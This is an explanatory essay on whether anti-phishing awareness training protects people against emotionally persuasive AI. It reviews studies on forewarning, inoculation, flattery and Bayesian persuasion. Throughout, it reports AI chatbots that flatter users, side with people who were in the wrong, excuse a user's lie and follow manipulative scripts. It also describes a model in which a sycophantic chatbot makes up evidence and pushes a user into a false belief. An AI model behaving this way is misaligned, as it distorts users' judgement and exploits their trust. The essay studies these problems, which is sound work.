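# Does anti-phishing awareness training protect people against emotionally persuasive AI?

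## What anti-phishing training teaches and how emotionally persuasive AI works

A phishing message pretends to come from a trusted sender to get someone to click, log in, pay or reveal information. Many employers use anti-phishing awareness training, which includes courses, quizzes and mock attacks, to teach staff to spot these messages. Emotionally persuasive AI is a newer problem in which conversational AI influences people through warmth, validation, intimacy or emotional appeals, whether its operator intends this or it is a side effect of how the company trained the system.

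Anti-phishing training might help against emotionally persuasive AI because phishing and this kind of AI both work through misplaced trust. Employers already pay for the training, so if the suspicion people learn to apply to email carried over to chatbots, much of the workforce would have some protection at no extra cost. If it does not carry over, trained employees may feel safer than they are.

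Psychologists have also developed ways to teach people to resist manipulation. The simplest is forewarning, or telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Inoculation adds a weakened form of the persuasion, along with a refutation, so that people can practise resisting it. Prebunking applies inoculation to misinformation, usually by teaching common manipulation techniques. All three happen in advance, as a phishing course does, whereas a just-in-time warning appears with a suspect message or request.

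### What a phishing course contains

Courses differ in wording, but most teach roughly the same checklist:

- **Sender.** Does the address really belong to the person or organisation named?
- **Link.** Where does it lead, as opposed to where the text suggests it leads?
- **Urgency.** Is there a deadline or a threat that discourages thinking?
- **Authority.** Does the writer lean on the standing of a boss, a bank or the IT department?
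- **Verify and report.** Do not act from inside the message. Check through a channel you already trust, then tell the security team.

Anti-phishing training usually comes in two forms. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes both at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Once a year, each employee had to complete an online course of instructional videos and quizzes on a broad range of security threats, including phishing. About once a month, the organisation also sent staff a simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicked the link was immediately shown a page that revealed the trick and gave a short lesson, a method called embedded training.

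Ho and colleagues compared four versions of that page. Two gave general advice, one as plain text and the other as a question-and-answer exercise. The other two used the same formats but showed the email the employee had just fallen for, and the text version marked its warning signs in red. The benefit over no training was small. The important point for the AI question is that the pages trained employees to look at one finished message and find the features that give it away.

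### Three situations

"Emotionally persuasive AI" covers cases that differ a good deal, and a lesson that helps in one may be useless in another.

A **chatbot told to argue a case** promotes something its operator chose in advance, such as a political position or a product. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and reports that AI systems can outdo human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The case may be a good one, but the difficulty for the user is that the chatbot would argue for it even if it were not.

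An **assistant or companion that flatters and comforts** may do so without anyone behind it wanting to change the user's mind. The usual problem is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a form it calls social sycophancy, in which the AI affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The AI can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by telling someone who confesses to doing wrong that they did nothing wrong.

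Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they are to blame. In every post, the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers tune models on what users prefer, so sycophancy can grow without anyone asking for it.

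A **scammer's AI posing as a person** is the closest of these to phishing, because a criminal uses it to deceive the victim about who is speaking. AISI cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. In romance-baiting, the version aimed at private individuals, the scammer spends weeks building romantic or friendly trust before steering the victim into a fake investment.

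### How readily people act on what a chatbot tells them

The first version of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of these participants said they had followed the advice. The trial has since grown to 6,474 participants. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites the newer result that up to 79% followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% did so even for high-stakes recommendations.

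It would be easy to read too much into 79%. The figure rests on what people said they did. In the first version, 59.5% of a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice, so the effect of discussing a personal problem was about 16 percentage points. And the advice was mostly sound. The researchers' own review judged 0.09% of the AI's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Following decent advice is not a failure of vigilance. What the trial does establish is that people take a chatbot seriously enough to act on it in their own lives, and they did so although the researchers had told them that the adviser was an AI and that they should treat its advice with caution. (Everyone received that caution, so the trial cannot show whether it had any effect.)

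Results differ when real money is at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.80 among those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant, even though people found the AI far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people had little to resist. Nobody had told the AI to push in any direction, and when it named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

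### Five differences from phishing

| | Phishing email | Chatbot told to argue a case | Assistant that flatters and comforts | Scammer's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of contact** | One message | Often one conversation | Days to months | Weeks before any request |
| **Visible cues** | Address, link, deadline | One-sidedness, for a user who knows the other side | Praise and agreement, which pass for kindness | Few until money comes up |
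| **A single wrong act** | Yes | Rarely; a belief shifts | Rarely; a judgement drifts | Yes, but late |
| **Who sought the contact** | The sender | Either side | The user | Usually the scammer |
| **The source** | False | Real but biased | Real but biased | False |

The length of contact with an AI matters because familiarity builds up. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the AIs remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile of the user drawn from a questionnaire, and some had neither. The study tested, among other things, whether personalisation makes people feel closer to the AI, but changes in how close people felt to it, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated contact. Phishing courses train people to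 make a judgement in a few seconds and don't cover how that judgement might differ on the fifth day of friendly contact.

Emotionally persuasive AI lacks the warning cues that anti-phishing training teaches, and the most visible sign of sycophancy, agreement, may lower people's guard, whereas a misspelt web address raises it once noticed. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). This is a correlation within one short study, and an adviser who agrees with someone may well not be manipulating them.

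A course on emotionally persuasive AI can't give people an instruction as simple as "don't click," because there is no single wrong act to avoid. Ho and colleagues could count a failure whenever someone clicked a link, but no comparable act marks the point at which a person talking over a quarrel with an AI becomes a little too sure of being right.

Phishing courses also rely on the message being unsolicited, but people go to an AI assistant themselves, often about private matters. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, analysed one million conversations and found that around 6% asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. A warning about unexpected contact would not apply to these users.

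Verifying a message's source exposes impersonation, because the real bank or manager will say they didn't send it. Checking does little about bias in a genuine source. Every participant who talked to the AI about the donation knew it was an AI, and they trusted it more than they trusted people.

### The checklist applied to both

An accounts clerk gets an email late on a Friday. The display name is the finance director's, but the address ends in a domain one letter away from the company's own. The sender wants the clerk to use a link to approve new bank details for a supplier within the hour, saying a flight is about to board. Every item on the checklist applies: the wrong address, the odd link destination, the tight deadline and the use of the director's rank. The clerk can check whether the request is real by calling the director's usual number, and can forward the email to the security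 team.

Stanford University (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asked an AI whether it was wrong to have lied to their girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. The AI acknowledged that this was unconventional, but wrote that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

The first four items on the same checklist would not have made the user suspicious. The sender is the assistant the user chose to open, there is no link or deadline, and the AI claims no authority, though its measured tone may lend it some. "Verify" is the only item that could have helped, because a friend (or the girlfriend) would probably have given a blunter answer, but people verify when something has made them suspicious. The user would also have had little to report, since security teams don't handle bad opinions.

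Such replies do contain a useful cue. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone could learn to look for that, but a lesson about sender addresses wouldn't teach it.

A scammer's AI falls between these two examples. For weeks, its messages might pass every check except a demand for independent proof of identity. Then it sends a link to an investment site, perhaps with an offer that closes soon. The checklist now applies, but by then the victim sees the sender as a friend and judges the request accordingly.

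### Transfer, and three ways of measuring success

Researchers who study learning use the word *transfer* for applying what was learned in one setting to another. Transfer is near when the settings are similar, as when a clerk who learned from a fake parcel notice spots a fake payroll email, and far when they are dissimilar. Going by the comparison above, resisting a flattering assistant or a chatbot that argues a case would be far transfer from a phishing course. Spotting a scammer's AI would be nearer, at least once it mentions money. Whether training protects people may well depend, then, on which kind of AI they face.

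The answer also depends on whether protection means recognition, which is noticing that a message or conversation is manipulative, or resistance, which is not being moved by it in belief or action, whether or not one recognised it. A person can have one without the other. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot whose script included manipulative turns, and let them flag anything that looked wrong. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, but still only 14% of the time, and they followed its steer in 73.3% of all decisions involving that tactic. For sycophancy the figures were 4% and 77%. These breakdowns were exploratory, the choices had no real consequences, and some people may have noticed a tactic without flagging it. Even so, a course that taught people to name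 manipulative tactics could improve recognition without changing their decisions much.

Discernment is the ability to tell trustworthy content from untrustworthy content. Suppose someone sorts ten phishing emails and ten genuine ones. Before training, they reject six of the phishing emails and two of the genuine ones. After training, they reject eight and four. This would look like an improvement on a test containing only phishing emails, but the difference between the two counts is still four, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. Discernment matters at least as much with chatbots as with email, because most of what an assistant tells people may be useful, and a user who rejects all of it loses the useful part too.

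No known experiment has trained people against phishing and then given them a warm, persuasive AI to talk to. Phishing trials test trainees on more phishing. Experiments with manipulative chatbots use other kinds of preparation, such as a briefing on the chatbot's tactics. Prebunking research might have connected these two lines of work, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues observe that it comes mostly from static media, where people don't have to tell manipulative remarks from helpful ones during a conversation. Any answer must therefore be inferred from related evidence, and the inference is weakest for flattering assistants, which have the least in common with phishing emails.

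## The case that awareness carries over

People who expect anti-phishing training to help against persuasive AI argue that there are only so many ways to persuade someone, so a criminal writing a phishing email and a company instructing a chatbot have to choose from much the same techniques. The best-known list, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, originally had six: people return favours, stick to what they have already said, follow the crowd, say yes to those they like, defer to authority and want whatever is about to run out. On this view, someone who knows the techniques and suspects the motive is harder to persuade, and that knowledge isn't specific to email. A shopper who has learned that "only two left at this price" is a sales line can spot it on a website or at a market stall, and should be able to spot it in a chat window too.

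On this view, a phishing course's advice about sender addresses and links goes out of date, but its advice about urgency and authority lasts, as does the habit of asking what the other side wants. Protection against a warm AI would depend heavily on that habit, because urgency and authority cover at most two of Cialdini's six techniques and a warm AI relies mainly on another, liking. The argument therefore holds only if people learn something broader than the examples their employer showed them.

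### Knowing what the other side wants

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argued that earlier researchers had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as an understanding of common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

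In Friestad and Wright's terms, a customer in a furniture shop is the target and the salesperson is the agent, and each has goals. The customer arrives knowing something about sofas, the shop and selling. The salesperson admires the customer's taste, which works as a compliment if the customer takes it as friendly conversation. But if it occurs to the customer that salespeople say this to everyone, the same words become a tactic. Friestad and Wright call this shift a change of meaning.

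The customer then judges whether the tactic is fair and likely to work, and decides how to respond based on their own goals. Someone who already wanted the sofa may still buy it. Afterwards the customer knows slightly more about selling and brings that knowledge to the next shop. People also learn by persuading others. According to the teaching notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, they can switch between the roles of target and agent and keep what they have learned, so anyone who has talked a friend into something already has some knowledge of persuasion.

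A chatbot might tell a user, "You've thought about your problem more deeply than most people do." A user who knows that companies tune chatbots to please may be as wary of this compliment as the customer is when the salesperson praises their taste. The carry-over argument is most plausible here because the user needs no new skill and only has to consider that someone might gain from the compliment.

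The thought does have to occur to them, though. The same teaching notes cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A phishing course might make the idea come to mind more easily, but it can do little to free up mental capacity for someone who is upset about a quarrel and typing at midnight.

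The model's wide use also doesn't show that a person's knowledge of one kind of persuasion carries over to another. Researchers have applied the model well beyond sales talk. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, for example, apply it to "washing", as in greenwashing, where a company's good deeds start to count against it once customers suspect the motive. But people who are suspicious of both advertising and greenwashing may have learned about each separately, and slowly.

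### What a warning does

If knowing the motive is what counts, telling people about it should help. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments in which researchers warned some participants that they were about to receive a message against their views. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, warned participants moved less toward it than those who got the same message without warning, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). At that difference, the typical warned participant was more resistant than about 65% of the unwarned ones. Warned participants moved less in 16 of the 17 studies.

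The warnings didn't have to be specific, which is probably the most useful finding here for the case that awareness carries over. The effect was 0.45 when experimenters said only that someone would try to persuade the participants, and 0.42 when they gave the topic and position but didn't mention any intent to persuade.

Wood and Quinn argue that people use a warning to think up objections, and the results fit this explanation well. Six experiments compared topics that mattered to participants now with topics that didn't, for instance by telling students that the university would introduce a new exam immediately or only years later. The warning's effect was 0.92 for the pressing topics and 0.01 for the others. The effect disappeared in three studies that gave participants an unrelated task between the warning and the message.

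Warnings should help most with problems people care about a great deal, and people often take such problems to an AI assistant. But a warning seems to do very little when people have no chance to think about it, and few users will spend time preparing objections to an assistant they have opened for help.

Warnings also reduced influence without removing it. In seven studies with a control group that got neither warning nor message, warned participants still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than the control group.

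In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, warned participants had already shifted towards the message by 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was large when they expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument concede early to avoid feeling gullible. The shift was shallow, since it disappeared when experimenters cancelled the message, but it is still a reason to be careful with warnings that emphasise how persuasive AI has become.

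The finding that warnings work is fairly solid, but Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, and they left out studies where participants received a different message from the one announced. Their analysis is therefore good evidence that a warning about a particular message helps against that message, but it doesn't test whether a warning about one kind of persuasion, such as phishing, helps against another, such as a chatbot's emotional appeals. The messages also opposed what participants believed, whereas a flattering assistant agrees with its user.

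### Inoculation

William McGuire, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, argued that people easily give up some of their most secure beliefs because they have never had to defend them. People avoid arguments against what they believe, so a belief that everyone around them shares is like a child raised in a germ-free room, who seems healthy but has no defences. More praise for the belief won't help, because the believer already thinks it is obvious, but a small dose of opposing arguments might.

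*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes two parts of an inoculation. The first is *threat*, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack, which gives people a reason to prepare. Seeing an unexpected counterargument can create threat, and so can an explicit forewarning, which therefore provides roughly half of an inoculation. The second part is *refutation*, in which people see weak arguments against their belief together with the answers to them.

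McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students and four health beliefs that hardly any of them doubted, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. He told the students that he was developing a test of analytic ability, and had them underline the key clause in each paragraph of some short essays. Some of these essays defended a belief. A *supportive* defence gave two reasons for the belief, while a *refutational* defence mentioned two arguments against it and refuted them. An attack followed, in the form of an essay of about 600 words arguing that the belief was mistaken. Some students read an attack that used the arguments they had just seen refuted, and others read one that used new arguments. For example, a student in the second group might read a rebuttal of the claim that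 annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and then an attack claiming that they encourage hypochondria.

Students rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15. With no defence and no attack, the average was 12.44. These are the averages after an attack:

| Defence read before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 (one figure for all attacks) | 9.94 |
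| Supportive only | (nothing refuted) | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

When attacked, an undefended belief lost 2.5 points. Refuting arguments against the belief beforehand prevented nearly 90% of that loss when the attack used the same arguments. Giving people reasons in favour of the belief prevented about a quarter of the loss, which was not statistically significant. Earlier studies had shown that refutation protects better than supportive reasons against the same arguments. McGuire designed this study mainly to test whether supportive reasons help when combined with a refutation, especially against new arguments.

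For decades nobody directly repeated the first experiment in this line of work, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had published the same year. Fransen and colleagues did so with 679 students from Dutch universities, using one of the original beliefs (that antibiotics have been of great benefit) and a modern one (that investing in education is important). The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Inoculated students resisted it better than those who had read supportive essays and those who had read nothing. The study was careful and preregistered, and it gives much stronger evidence for the basic effect than McGuire's own reporting did.

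The study also included only people who were sure of their beliefs from the start. Fransen and colleagues wanted initial beliefs to be strong and to vary little, so they excluded the 188 students who rated either belief below 10. Someone who asks an assistant whether they treated their sister badly usually has no firm, correct belief to protect.

Banas and Rains (2010) pooled the later experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Inoculated people resisted persuasion more than people with no preparation, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, and more than people who had received supportive messages. That is a moderate effect, close to the one for warnings alone. People who felt more threatened did not resist significantly more, even though, in inoculation theory, threat is what motivates people to resist. The protection also began to fade after about two weeks,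 which is a problem for a course that employees take only once a year.

Embedded training is already structured somewhat like an inoculation, with the simulated email as the harmless dose and the lesson as the refutation. This resemblance encourages the hope that the training builds resistance to more than the emails it uses, as a good inoculation is supposed to.

### How wide is the umbrella?

When people who have seen some arguments refuted also resist arguments they weren't shown, inoculation researchers call it *umbrella protection*. The whole case that awareness carries over depends on this effect, because no phishing course can cover everything a chatbot might write.

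McGuire's table offers mixed support. Refutation on its own gave no protection against new arguments: students who read one averaged 9.96, compared with 9.94 for students who had no defence. Earlier studies by McGuire and his colleagues had found some protection in the same situation, though less than against the arguments students had seen refuted. When students read both a refutation and a supportive essay, the average rose to 11.25, so they kept about half of what they would otherwise have lost. McGuire thought the refutation jolted students into wanting reasons for their belief, which the supportive essay then supplied.

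Later work is more favorable to the idea. Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, the usual citation for umbrella protection, suggests that inoculated people can resist arguments they haven't met. So the effect is probably real, though it doesn't appear reliably across experiments.

In McGuire's experiment, a new argument was a different objection to the same belief, made in the same sort of essay within the same two hours, so resisting it was near transfer. For a phishing course to protect people against a chatbot, the protection would have to extend to a different belief, often a different technique, and a conversation instead of a text. If McGuire was right about why the double defence worked, people also need both the motivation to resist and reasons that bear on the matter in hand. A phishing course may supply the motivation, but it doesn't give people reasons that bear on a decision such as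 whether to leave their job.

Defenders of carry-over reasonably reply that people can be inoculated against techniques instead of arguments. Someone who has learned to recognise a false choice between two options can in principle recognise it on any subject. Modern prebunking trials take this approach, which fits the persuasion knowledge model better than McGuire's version does because people learn how persuaders work, not just how to defend one belief.

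### From propaganda to chatbots

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies the argument to AI and proposes teaching AI literacy by letting learners encounter AI failures under supervision. The harmful patterns it targets include sycophancy, an assistant acting as a moral judge, and users copying AI-written messages word for word in their relationships. A course could expose learners to manageable doses of these patterns, just as prebunking exposes people to weakened propaganda.

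Komissarov expects learners to go through three phases. At first they are impressed by the AI and trust it too much. Then one of its failures harms them in some way, and their embarrassment serves the same function as threat in McGuire's theory. Finally they learn to sort its output into what they can accept, what they should check and what needs a human expert. Exercises start with creative tasks, where mistakes do little harm, and move on to factual and then personal ones.

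One student's experience shows how awareness might help against flattery. The student asked an AI for feedback on the statistics in a project. The AI praised the approach at length and missed a basic design error, which a classmate spotted at once. After that, the student asked the AI what was wrong with a piece of work before asking for its approval. This habit would be useful well beyond statistics.

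It is also an anecdote. Komissarov taught 57 students in an online programming course in autumn 2025, with an AI voice agent as co-teacher, and reports two such stories along with general impressions. There was no control group and no validated test of students' trust in AI before or after. Komissarov acknowledges these limits, calls the work theory-building, and lists what a proper test would need: random assignment to inoculation, ordinary instruction or nothing; a check on people's actual use of AI after a delay; and a measure of whether learning about one kind of AI distortion helps with another. Whether such umbrella protection exists for AI remains an open question.

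Komissarov also claims that instruction cannot replace the experience of being let down, and that a student who has only heard about AI errors will resist them less than one who has been fooled by an error. McGuire's results don't support this as directly as Komissarov suggests, because McGuire's students weren't fooled. They read about weak arguments and the answers to them, so their inoculation was itself a form of instruction. The claim may be true, but testing it would take a different experiment that compares people who have heard about a failure with people who have experienced one.

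The course is the most explicit attempt to extend inoculation to AI, but it teaches people to use AI better and largely leaves aside how they relate to it emotionally, including warmth and attachment. Komissarov raises this limitation unprompted, and it is the most important one for emotionally persuasive AI. Komissarov suggests that understanding how the technology works might make people less likely to treat it as an authority or a partner, but describes this as speculative and knows of no direct evidence for it.

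### What should happen if the argument is right

The case for carry-over is still worth taking seriously, partly because it makes predictions that experiments can check.

If knowing the motive protects people, a general warning that an AI may be trying to persuade them should reduce its influence, even when the warning doesn't say in which direction. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, based a warning on this reasoning and found that it reduced the influence of chatbots arguing about politics. Wood and Quinn's results suggest that such a warning should help most on questions that matter to the user now, and least when something distracts the user between reading the warning and starting to talk to the AI.

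If knowing about manipulation techniques protects people, training should also work against techniques it didn't cover. A fair test would teach people about some techniques, expose them to others, and measure both what they notice and what they decide. It would also include honest persuasion, to check whether people can tell it from manipulation or have just become more suspicious of everything.

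The prediction is bolder for phishing courses. Employees who have learned to distrust a hurried email from the finance director should be less easily persuaded by a friendly chatbot than untrained colleagues are, even though their training never mentioned chatbots.

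## The case that awareness does not carry over

People who doubt that awareness carries over argue that knowing about persuasion changes what people think of a persuader, but that the effect of warmth doesn't depend much on what they think. Someone can conclude that an assistant is biased and still leave the conversation feeling understood. If that feeling is what moves them, a lower opinion of the assistant won't protect them much. People who make this argument can still accept that most of us know a good deal about persuasion and apply that knowledge widely.

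In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that warnings affect how people deliberately evaluate an AI, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood, validated and cared for. They add that flattery may be harder to discount than misinformation because it is about the person hearing it rather than something in the outside world.

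Recognising a phishing email is nearly all it takes to resist it. Once an accounts clerk realises that the finance director didn't write the email, the clerk has no desire to pay the fake invoice. Recognising emotional persuasion may not remove its appeal in the same way, because a compliment can still be pleasant to hear when the listener knows exactly why someone gave it.

### Flattery that people see through

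Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied how insincere flattery affects people who recognise it (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense, then rated the leaflet and the store. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly identified the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive. But participants given only five seconds per question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than those who could take their time.

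Chan and Sengupta attribute this to people holding two attitudes at once. The compliment produces an automatic good feeling, which they call the implicit attitude. On reflection, people judge the store less favorably because the compliment seems insincere, and this judgment is the explicit attitude. The explicit attitude doesn't replace the implicit one. In the abstract reproduced in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, they conclude that the implicit attitude has more influential consequences.

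In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If the stores were otherwise equally attractive, 54% is close to the 50% expected without flattery, so awareness seems to have worked quite well while people had their reasons in mind. Its effect then wore off faster than the compliment's, so awareness may help mainly while it is fresh.

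Bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, lowered participants' explicit attitude toward it but did not change their implicit attitude. Self-affirmation did help. Participants who first wrote about a good trait of their own were not affected by the flattery, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves were more susceptible. People who talk to an AI assistant about a quarrel or a failure probably resemble the second group.

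These were small experiments about shopping. One involved 55 students and a fictional store, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, and choosing the wrong coupon costs very little. A simpler explanation for the five-second result is also that hurried people hadn't yet thought about the store's motive. People who believe awareness carries over would expect that too, since they accept that suspicion takes mental effort.

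An older experiment is closer to AI because the flattery came from a computer. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew that it had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, rated their performance higher and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise. The groups had only about 14 people each and no decision was at stake, so the experiment shows that known flattery from a computer can feel good, but not that it changes what people do.

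Some users of today's chatbots recognise flattery and want it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users there had found ways to detect sycophancy, such as proposing a deliberately bad business idea or putting the same question to a different AI. Many found it irritating, and some wrote instructions to suppress it. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation for emotional support. Teaching people to spot flattery would do little for those who already recognise it and find it comforting. However, people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users, and those who wrote instructions to suppress sycophancy are evidence that awareness can help.

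### Other people fall for this

A warning can also fail because people believe it but assume it applies to somebody else. Phillips Davison described this *third-person effect* in 1983. In a passage Monck quotes in *The Third Person Effect*, Davison predicts that people exposed to a persuasive message will expect it to affect others more than themselves.

Some people who think they are less impressionable than others may be right, but they can't all be less impressionable than one another. PsyBlog's *Third-Person Effect Theory*, a popular summary of the research, describes studies that compared people's guesses with measured persuasion. Participants thought the message would not affect them, but it influenced them as much as anyone else. The summary also cites a review of 32 studies that reached similar conclusions.

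An employee might therefore learn from a course that AI flattery sways people, but feel immune to it and do nothing differently. People who feel immune see no reason to prepare the objections that, according to Wood and Quinn, make warnings work.

The same thing happens with phishing. E. Blair Cox and colleagues at New York University showed 146 participants 12 phishing emails based on real ones, and people tended to think themselves less likely than others to fall for such scams (Reynolds, 2020). NYU Tandon's *It's not me — it's you* gives part of the reason, which is that people use figures on how common a mistake is to predict what others will do, but overlook them when predicting their own behaviour. If a security team announces that one in five employees clicked on last month's test, staff may think their colleagues more likely to be fooled without changing their view of their own risk.

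Embedded training has an advantage here because employees read the lesson just after clicking on a simulated phishing email, which makes it hard to dismiss the risk as other people's problem. But the click shows that they are vulnerable to fake emails, and they can accept that while still feeling sure that no chatbot could persuade them.

It is uncertain how strongly people believe they are exempt from AI's influence. *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023) reviews the research and describes its problems and complexities as well as its findings. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised that they too were easily influenced. It is probably easier to admit that a fake video might fool you than to admit that you think you were right about your sister only because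 a chatbot agreed, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

The argument so far relies on human weaknesses, such as enjoying praise or feeling exceptional, but economists have another that applies even to a perfectly rational person who knows what the persuader is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

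A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with a worse investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones:

| Per 100 defendants | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 | 70 |
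| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge knows all of this. When the evidence points to guilt, she works out that 30 of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles a tie in the prosecutor's favour. A slightly more accurate investigation would break the tie and lose the prosecutor almost no convictions.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

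The trick works because the judge's decision changes only when her belief crosses a threshold. The prosecutor loses nothing by letting her learn that 40 defendants are innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway. Her remaining doubt is all about the other group, and it is the most she can have and still convict.

By her own standard, the judge is no worse off. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has taken all the benefit of the evidence. The judge could limit the damage by convicting only when she is at least 90% sure, which would allow the prosecutor at most about 33 convictions. Knowing the prosecutor's strategy doesn't protect her, but requiring more certainty before acting does, and a course could teach that.

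The example fits a chatbot told to argue a case, whose operator can decide which facts it brings up. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chose the evidence and can count on an honest report, and a chatbot's user has neither advantage. But the user can look for evidence elsewhere, while the judge has to rely on the prosecutor's investigation.

### Rational users and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model to test whether a flattering chatbot can mislead a rational user even without steering them toward a particular conclusion. They wanted to explain *delusional spiralling*, in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for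 office work and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe.

In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe (they are) and begins at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. At 50% confidence she is equally likely to say "safe" or "dangerous", and as her confidence in one answer grows, she voices it more often.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
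3. The chatbot reports one piece. In some replies it is impartial and picks at random. In the rest it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making something up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

If a user takes the chatbot to be impartial, her confidence in "dangerous" rises from 50% to 60% after one report in its favour, and to 69% after a second. Once reports for "dangerous" outnumber those for "safe" by twelve, her confidence passes 99%. The risk is a feedback loop in which a user who leans towards "dangerous" says so more often, and the chatbot then supplies more evidence for it.

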